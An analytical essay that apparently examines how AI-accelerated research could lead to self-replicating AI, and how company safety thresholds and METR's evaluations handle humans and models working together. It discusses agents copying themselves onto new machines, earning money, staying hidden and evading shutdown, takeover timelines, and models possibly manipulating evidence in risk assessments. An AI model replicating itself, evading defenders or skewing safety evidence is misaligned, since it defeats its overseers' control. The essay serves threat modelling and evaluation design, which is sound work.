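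Cunningham and colleagues call a burst like this a growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that part 100 times as efficient, total compute falls to 50.5% of its original level, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Some parts also have a maximum efficiency. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can only double in efficiency.

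These limits weaken the case for an explosion more than the case for a large acceleration. If a tenth of the work stayed at human speed, Amdahl's law would still allow research to go up to ten times as fast, and that tenth could shrink as models improved. Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more computers. This loop is slower than the one through algorithms, but it can ease the limit on compute.

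### Cotra's extrapolation and the replies

Cotra argues that METR's findings naively imply superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every field) within a year if the acceleration compounds. Doubling the rate of progress already requires making researchers perhaps 10 times as productive. If AI keeps improving, researchers will soon need much less than the month or so they now take to do a year's worth of their former work, and they will produce the next improvement sooner still.

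A hypothetical example shows how quickly research could speed up. Suppose research now goes at twice the old pace, and the pace doubles again after each year's worth of progress at the old rate. The first year's worth takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. Any number of years' worth of progress would then fit within a single year. If the pace instead rises from 2 to 3 and then to 3.5, with each increase half as large as the last, it never passes 4, and the company makes about 2.6 years' worth of progress in the year. Both cases start from the doubling that METR estimated, so we cannot tell from that estimate alone which is right.

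The conclusion therefore depends on how strongly the gain compounds. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That supports Cotra, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it. Mowshowitz also thinks a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but says the extrapolation could fail if the estimates are wrong, an unseen bottleneck appears, or the companies stop.

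*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a different objection. It accepts that AI is already helping people build better models, but distinguishes this from wider effects on society, which depend on other people adopting the technology. It suggests that more capable AI will do less to overcome many of the barriers to these effects than people assume. This objection is strong against forecasts of sudden economic change but weaker against self-replicating AI, because an agent that copies itself does not need society to adopt it.

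Expert opinion still varies widely. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Even 20% is high for an event of this size, and the two agreed that either probability would justify a serious plan.

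### Forecasts that were too low

Kokotajlo's group had itself expected slower progress. In forecasts less than three months old, even under its most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied this speedup. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than the world's best human researchers. Before the revision, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this a 50% chance before 2029.

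The forecasters checked the new forecast in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress without further acceleration gives a date in the second half of 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 if it has to match the acceleration of 1.7, and a later date if it also has to match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May. These results are less independent than they look, because METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other evidence. If the 1.7 figure is too high, several of the dates are too early.

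Other people also moved their forecasts earlier. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes going from expecting "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects the views of many sceptics along with further revisions, including a warning from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Forecasters who underestimated one measurement may have had a poor model of the whole process, so their new dates deserve wide margins of error in both directions.

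### Why the experts disagree

Many researchers already took the possibility seriously before the acceleration became public. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

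Seventeen participants described a similar sequence in which AI first speeds up researchers, then handles parts of projects while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles without people. One professor expected that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means." Participants disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were.

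The 25 participants are not a representative sample of the field. Of the 182 people they invited, Field and colleagues found many through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal recommendations. People who think the subject matters were probably more likely to accept. The gap between academics and company researchers could reflect inside knowledge at the companies or differences in who chooses to work there.

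The July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe helps explain why such disagreements persist. Participants had four different pictures of how automation might proceed:

| Picture | What happens to AI research | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI automates more and more of the work, and the gains compound | Falls towards zero |
| Fizzle | Automation spreads, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next | Shrinks, while AI's abilities level off |
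| Amdahl's law | Some steps stay at human speed and limit the whole | Stays close and necessary |
| Expanding pie | Research keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do | Stays central, even if progress is very fast |

New evidence may not settle which view is right, because each side can explain results that seem to count against it. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited intelligence, while others blamed poor software that developers would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, people who expect fast progress take it as a sign that more will follow, while others reply that the remaining tasks are of a harder kind.

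The doubling at Anthropic counts against an early fizzle, but we would expect it at this stage under any of the other three pictures. The expanding pie matters most for the assisted route, because research could then speed up enormously while people stay involved throughout.

### From faster research to a system that can replicate

Faster AI research leads to self-replicating AI only if the skills needed for replication improve along with other AI capabilities. Scores on existing replication tests have risen steeply with each generation of general-purpose models, but the tests were not designed to measure the link between replication skills and general progress.

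Toner and colleagues expect an AI that automates AI research to be good at writing code, running experiments and managing computing resources. An agent needs much the same skills to install a model on a new machine and keep it running. Greater reliability also helps, even if the agent learns no new skills. An agent that gets each of ten independent steps right 80% of the time finishes all ten in 11% of attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 95% increases that to 60%.

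Earning money, passing identity checks and staying hidden overlap less with research. Workshop participants disagreed about whether skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. Some thought it obviously would, while others expected AI to need large amounts of data from each new field or a long series of real experiments. Such experiments would be risky for an agent learning to evade defenders, since each failure could get its copies shut down and show the defenders what to look for.

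Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful elsewhere. The research feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. Progress could speed up most on tasks that a program can check quickly, such as getting a new copy to answer a request, and much less on keeping that copy hidden for a year. The most likely early result of faster research is therefore a system that can install copies easily but still needs money, accounts or safe machines, which a person could supply on the assisted route.

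### Whether anyone would notice in time

The company would have the first chance to notice, but it might misjudge its own position, as METR thinks Anthropic may have done in its August report. Replication is easier to check than acceleration, because a test can show whether a copy works. The company still has to run that test on its internal models, and often enough. If the pace of progress has doubled, a company that tests every six months will see as much progress between tests as it used to see in a year.

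Outsiders would have less chance to notice faster research. Seventeen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to keep more of their best coding and research systems for internal use. The most common reason was competitive advantage. Toner and colleagues warn that research could accelerate greatly inside companies with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate elsewhere. They add that benchmarks can give early warning of new abilities, but data on how companies use AI arrive late.

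Faster research also leaves less time to build safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki do not quantify the gap between AI's abilities and human control, because there is no agreed unit for measuring either. They caution that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may have some margin.

AI can help build safeguards too, but Amdahl's law also applies to that work. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build and the danger is two years away at the old pace of research. If research doubles in speed, the danger arrives in 12 months, six months before the safeguard. If AI can do half of the safeguard work ten times as fast, the safeguard takes about 10 months and is ready in time, but if AI can speed up only a quarter of the work by that much, it takes about 14 months and arrives two months too late.

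Safety research that consists of coding and experiments might speed up as much as the rest of AI research. But passing laws, negotiating with rival companies and persuading cloud providers to look for rogue agents mostly happen at human speed. A delay between AI automating research and AI gaining broad real-world abilities would give people more time for this work, but only if they knew that research had sped up.

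## How safety policies and tests treat people and models working together

Several AI companies have published safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger precautions. The earliest thresholds concerned what a model could do alone. Newer ones also cover research that speeds up while people still direct it, and in November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met one of these. The tests for the thresholds have changed less, and most still examine models without people working alongside them.

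### From replication to the pace of research

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, treated self-replication as a reason for stronger precautions. A model would require them if it succeeded at 50% of a set of autonomous tasks. Anthropic dropped this rule in October 2024. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It later decided that replication at the level it first had in mind did not justify the stricter safeguards. From then on, reaching that level would only prompt more testing and faster preparation.

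The 2024 revision also added a threshold for AI that could greatly advance AI development, and Anthropic split this threshold in two in March 2025. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reaches the lower threshold when it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. It reaches the higher one when it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", and the policy then calls for security strong enough to stop governments from stealing the model's weights.

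The higher threshold covered AI-assisted research, since a model could accelerate research dramatically while people still did part of every project. But the test for it measured only what a model could do alone. Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out if a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This assumes that no model will speed up research dramatically until it can do such tasks unaided. The assumption was reasonable in early 2025, when METR found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, but it excludes the case in which engineers benefit greatly from giving a model smaller pieces of work.

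### METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report

By February 2026, Claude models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so in that month's Risk Report Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. It argued that the model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed that spring and published in May, agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence too weak to show it.

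Part of the problem was the survey's answer scale. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 40% or at zero.

The survey's wording also favored a reassuring answer. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and it put the key question under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason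 to think the company had pressed them hard, but it received only summaries of the conversations. METR also found in its original review that Anthropic had counted one person who never directly answered the question as a "no". It updated the review because it expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR's most relevant objection to the assisted route was about Anthropic's reasoning, and it would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. METR described a company in which AI writes all the code, runs all the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the overall direction of research. Progress could then speed up enormously and bring about the risks Anthropic was assessing, even though no model had replaced the researchers, so showing that full automation is far off does not rule out those risks.

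METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and customers had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the Risk Report alone. Evidence from customer use is only available for models that have been on sale for some time, and companies use their newest models internally first.

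METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option as low as 1%. It also suggested tracking measures that might reveal acceleration earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on different research inputs. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review but had the right to veto its publication. METR hopes to exclude that right from future agreements.

### The two ways to meet Anthropic's current threshold

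Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold for automated research in April and again in July. Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the threshold. One, full substitution, requires models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. This test excludes assisted work, since a model that did 95% of the staff's work would still fall short.

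The other is "dramatic acceleration", which depends on how fast AI improves and not on who does which task. It has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The new rate is double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
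- The automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or "general productivity".
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The two baselines can give different results. Suppose Anthropic's fastest sustained pace without AI was 1 unit of progress a year, but discoveries have since become harder and it would now manage only 0.6 without AI. If AI raises the pace to 1.5, the company is moving 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI but only 1.5 times as fast as its earlier peak, so the threshold is not met.

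In July, Anthropic deliberately tied the threshold to the pace of overall progress. It reasoned that steady or slowing progress may well stay that way, and that the threshold should detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The choice makes sense for that purpose, but a company could come to depend on AI for most of its progress and still reach a self-replicating agent at an ordinary pace, without meeting the threshold.

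The phrase "general productivity" is another weak point. If a model's advice leads a researcher to drop a bad experiment, the researcher becomes more productive, but nothing has been automated. Anthropic could reasonably count that gain either as AI's contribution or as one of the other factors. Such gains will make up a larger share of the total as people and models work more closely together.

Of the four thresholds in version 3.4, one covers automated research, two cover chemical and biological weapons, and one covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (where people rely heavily on AI that has harmful goals and access to sensitive systems). None is about self-replication, so if a company's model gained the ability to copy itself as a by-product, that ability alone would not meet any of them.

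### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe the threshold to investors when it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed over two weeks.

| Date of filing | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| October 26, 2026 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2, 2026 | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
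| November 10, 2026 | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, only a few weeks before the first filing. On November 6, between the second and third filings, Cotra, who had not taken part in METR's investigation or seen the redacted evidence, argued that the company had already crossed the threshold.

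The policy's wording leaves some room to disagree with Cotra. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires comparing it with the fastest sustained pace, which may have been higher. METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the threshold, but Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

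Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. One day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it only expects.

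Faster progress shows up in benchmarks only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will always decide late. Acting on expectations avoids this delay, but outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not describe publicly.

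After the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz predicted that if a company's model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. The removal of the replication rule in 2024 and the repeated rewriting of the research threshold give the prediction some support. In November, however, Anthropic declared the research threshold met, although it could have waited for a model that clearly crossed it. Zinner found no separate announcement of this in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

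### What changes once the threshold is met

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability. Anthropic had pledged to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped its safety measures, so crossing a capability threshold could have meant stopping. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

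Meeting the threshold now commits Anthropic to funding ambitious research on security, testing Claude's behaviour more systematically and improving its own efforts to find ways around its safeguards. It must also collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. These logs are the measure best suited to the assisted route, because they would record what people and models did together. But having AI search them adds to the work that people approve without fully understanding.

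People and models are starting to assess risk together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the danger from misaligned models. In version 3.4, Anthropic warns that AI may do much of the research behind such assessments once the threshold is met, and recommends that developers carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

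Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, which it does not promise to take alone. For example, a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The controls should cover everyone up to the chief executive. This part of the policy is the most relevant to sponsorship, because an employee with access to a powerful model and the company's computers could give an agent everything it lacks.

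Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and it cannot. Neither situation seems likely soon because competition at the frontier is close.

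A model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and its public version is significantly redacted, the detailed rules for outside review require Anthropic to give reviewers an almost unredacted version, on which they comment publicly. A determination based on future models does not clearly trigger these rules, although Anthropic's plans for the threshold include outside review in more general terms.

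According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, Anthropic also said in the November 2 filing that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models fully autonomously without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. It was considering policy changes to preserve human control. If the company keeps humans involved in this way, any dangerous system it builds will come from the assisted route. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as substantial understanding, which the comprehension audits proposed by Bodkin and colleagues would test.

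### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, covers assisted work because it compares a model to a mid-career engineer assisting each researcher. If researchers spend half their week coding and the assistant takes over all of it, they can do twice as much, and High corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 2. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic was 2.5, so OpenAI's models would meet the threshold if its staff had gained as much. OpenAI's reported tests of its gpt-oss models could not have measured this uplift, because the models did the tasks alone.

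OpenAI's Critical threshold is recursive self-improvement. The company would recognise it by an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or by a generation of progress taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The measure of time would cover assisted work, but it is very demanding. With Greenblatt's constants and training compute growing at its old rate, progress five times as fast needs algorithms to improve seven times as fast, and therefore a researcher uplift of

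7^(1/0.55) ≈ 34,

compared with 5.3 for a doubling. Greenblatt's formula may not hold for changes this large. Still, engineers and models could together push progress to four times its 2024 pace without meeting this indicator.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, included a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to keep copies of themselves running on rented hardware. That level was gone by February 2025, and the September 2025 version had two levels for AI research. A model reaches one when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google's AI researchers at comparable cost, and the other when the company has used it to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates. The acceleration level covers research that people do with a model's help, but it applies only after the acceleration has happened and does not define "substantially".

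All three companies have therefore moved from thresholds for replication towards thresholds for the pace of research. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists autonomous replication and adaptation only as a subject for further study. The newer thresholds deal better with recursive self-improvement, including when people take part, but worse with someone adapting a published model or paying for an agent's machines, because neither activity would speed up a company's research.

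### Ways to test people and models together

In 2025, Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson argued for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and testers score the pair. They were mainly concerned that tests without people encourage developers to replace workers instead of helping them. Testers could also use centaur evaluations to measure danger, in at least four ways.

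| Method | Cost | Likely bias | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of people with and without a model | Participants' pay, about $74,000 for METR's 2025 trial | People who benefit most from AI refuse to work without it | Whether the pair can do things that neither could do alone |
| Replication task with measured human help | Security specialists and a sealed network | A skilled helper makes the model look more capable | Months of staying hidden and adapting |
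| Research task done alone and with help | Weeks of researchers' time and thousands of dollars of compute per attempt | Testers pick problems with answers they can grade | Small savings spread across a whole company |
| Company-wide indicators with outside access | About 28 weeks of one person's time for METR's work at Anthropic | The company influences what outsiders see and publish | What caused the change |

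Testers could fairly easily add human help to existing replication tests and measure it. The helper would be limited to a fixed list of actions, such as passing on an error message, restarting the agent with a summary, giving advice or carrying out a step. Testers would log each action and the time it took, and could then report how many minutes of help the agent needs to succeed half the time.

Suppose this figure falls from 60 minutes to 20 and then to 5 over three generations of models. All three might fail a fully autonomous evaluation, but testers could see from the falling figure that the next model may need no help. To find out how much the helper contributes, testers would also have helpers attempt the task without a model. The main objection is that such a test teaches people how to build self-replicating agents, so testers would have to limit who takes part and keep some of the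 results secret.

Company-wide indicators come closest to measuring what Anthropic's threshold covers, but outsiders usually see much less than METR did that autumn. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's research abilities mainly from information that the company supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. Benchmark scores are weak evidence of how much more a research team achieves with the model than without it.

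A company could learn more by staggering the internal release of a new model. If it gave the model to a random half of its teams a month before the rest, it could compare how much useful research each half produced. Changes in hiring, compute or strategy would affect both halves about equally, so the method would help separate AI's contribution from other causes. However, half the teams would have to wait an extra month for the model. Teams also share code and ideas, so those without the model would benefit from it indirectly, and the comparison would understate its effect.

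### A trial with three arms

None of these methods directly tests the second premise of the argument for the assisted route, that people can succeed with a model too weak to succeed alone. A direct test has to allow help while participants build the system and forbid it afterwards.

In one possible design, each participant has a week and a fixed compute budget to build an agent around the same open-weight model, such as the Qwen model that copied itself in a third of Air and colleagues' attempts. They can write new scaffolding or fine-tune the model. The trial has three arms:

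1. Engineers build the agent without AI assistance.
2. A leading AI model builds it without people.
3. Engineers build it together with the leading model.

Testers then leave each finished agent to run without help on a sealed network of servers that its builders have never seen. An attempt succeeds if the agent copies itself in at least 80% of its runs. The scorers do not know who built each agent.

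The invented results below show how to interpret the trial.

| Engineers alone | Model alone | Together | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 50% | Supports the premise |
| 20% | 10% | 28% | Working together adds nothing beyond having two separate tries |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | Engineers can do it without AI, so the model makes no difference |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | The model no longer needs people, and a fully autonomous evaluation is enough |
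| 20% | 50% | 40% | People get in the way |

The figure of 28% is what one would get by letting the engineers and the model work separately and counting a success if either succeeded:

1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28.

A result in the first row is plausible but not guaranteed. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. If that pattern holds for building agents, the premise is true of models weaker than engineers and stops being true some time after models overtake engineers.

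Repeating the trial for each generation of the leading model, with new engineers each time but the same open-weight model, would measure how much earlier self-replicating AI arrives by the assisted route.

With 40 attempts in each arm, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 50%. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in 2025, the engineers in two arms would cost

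2 × 40 × 40 hours × $150 = $480,000

for each generation, before paying for compute. An AI company could easily afford this, but most outside evaluators would struggle to. Smaller differences, such as that between 28% and 50%, would take roughly twice as many attempts.

Many of the best engineers might refuse to join because one arm works without AI, the same problem that undermined METR's second productivity trial. But a single week of well-paid work on a fixed task should deter fewer of them than months of doing their own jobs without AI. Participants also could not hold back particular tasks, because the task would be fixed.

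A week is also too short to show what a team could achieve in a year, and the trial doesn't test earning money or avoiding shutdown. A company could still use the result as an early warning. In version 3.4, Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder precautions. A company could set such a threshold at the point where engineers and its latest model together build a working replicator in, say, a quarter of attempts, no matter how badly the model does alone.
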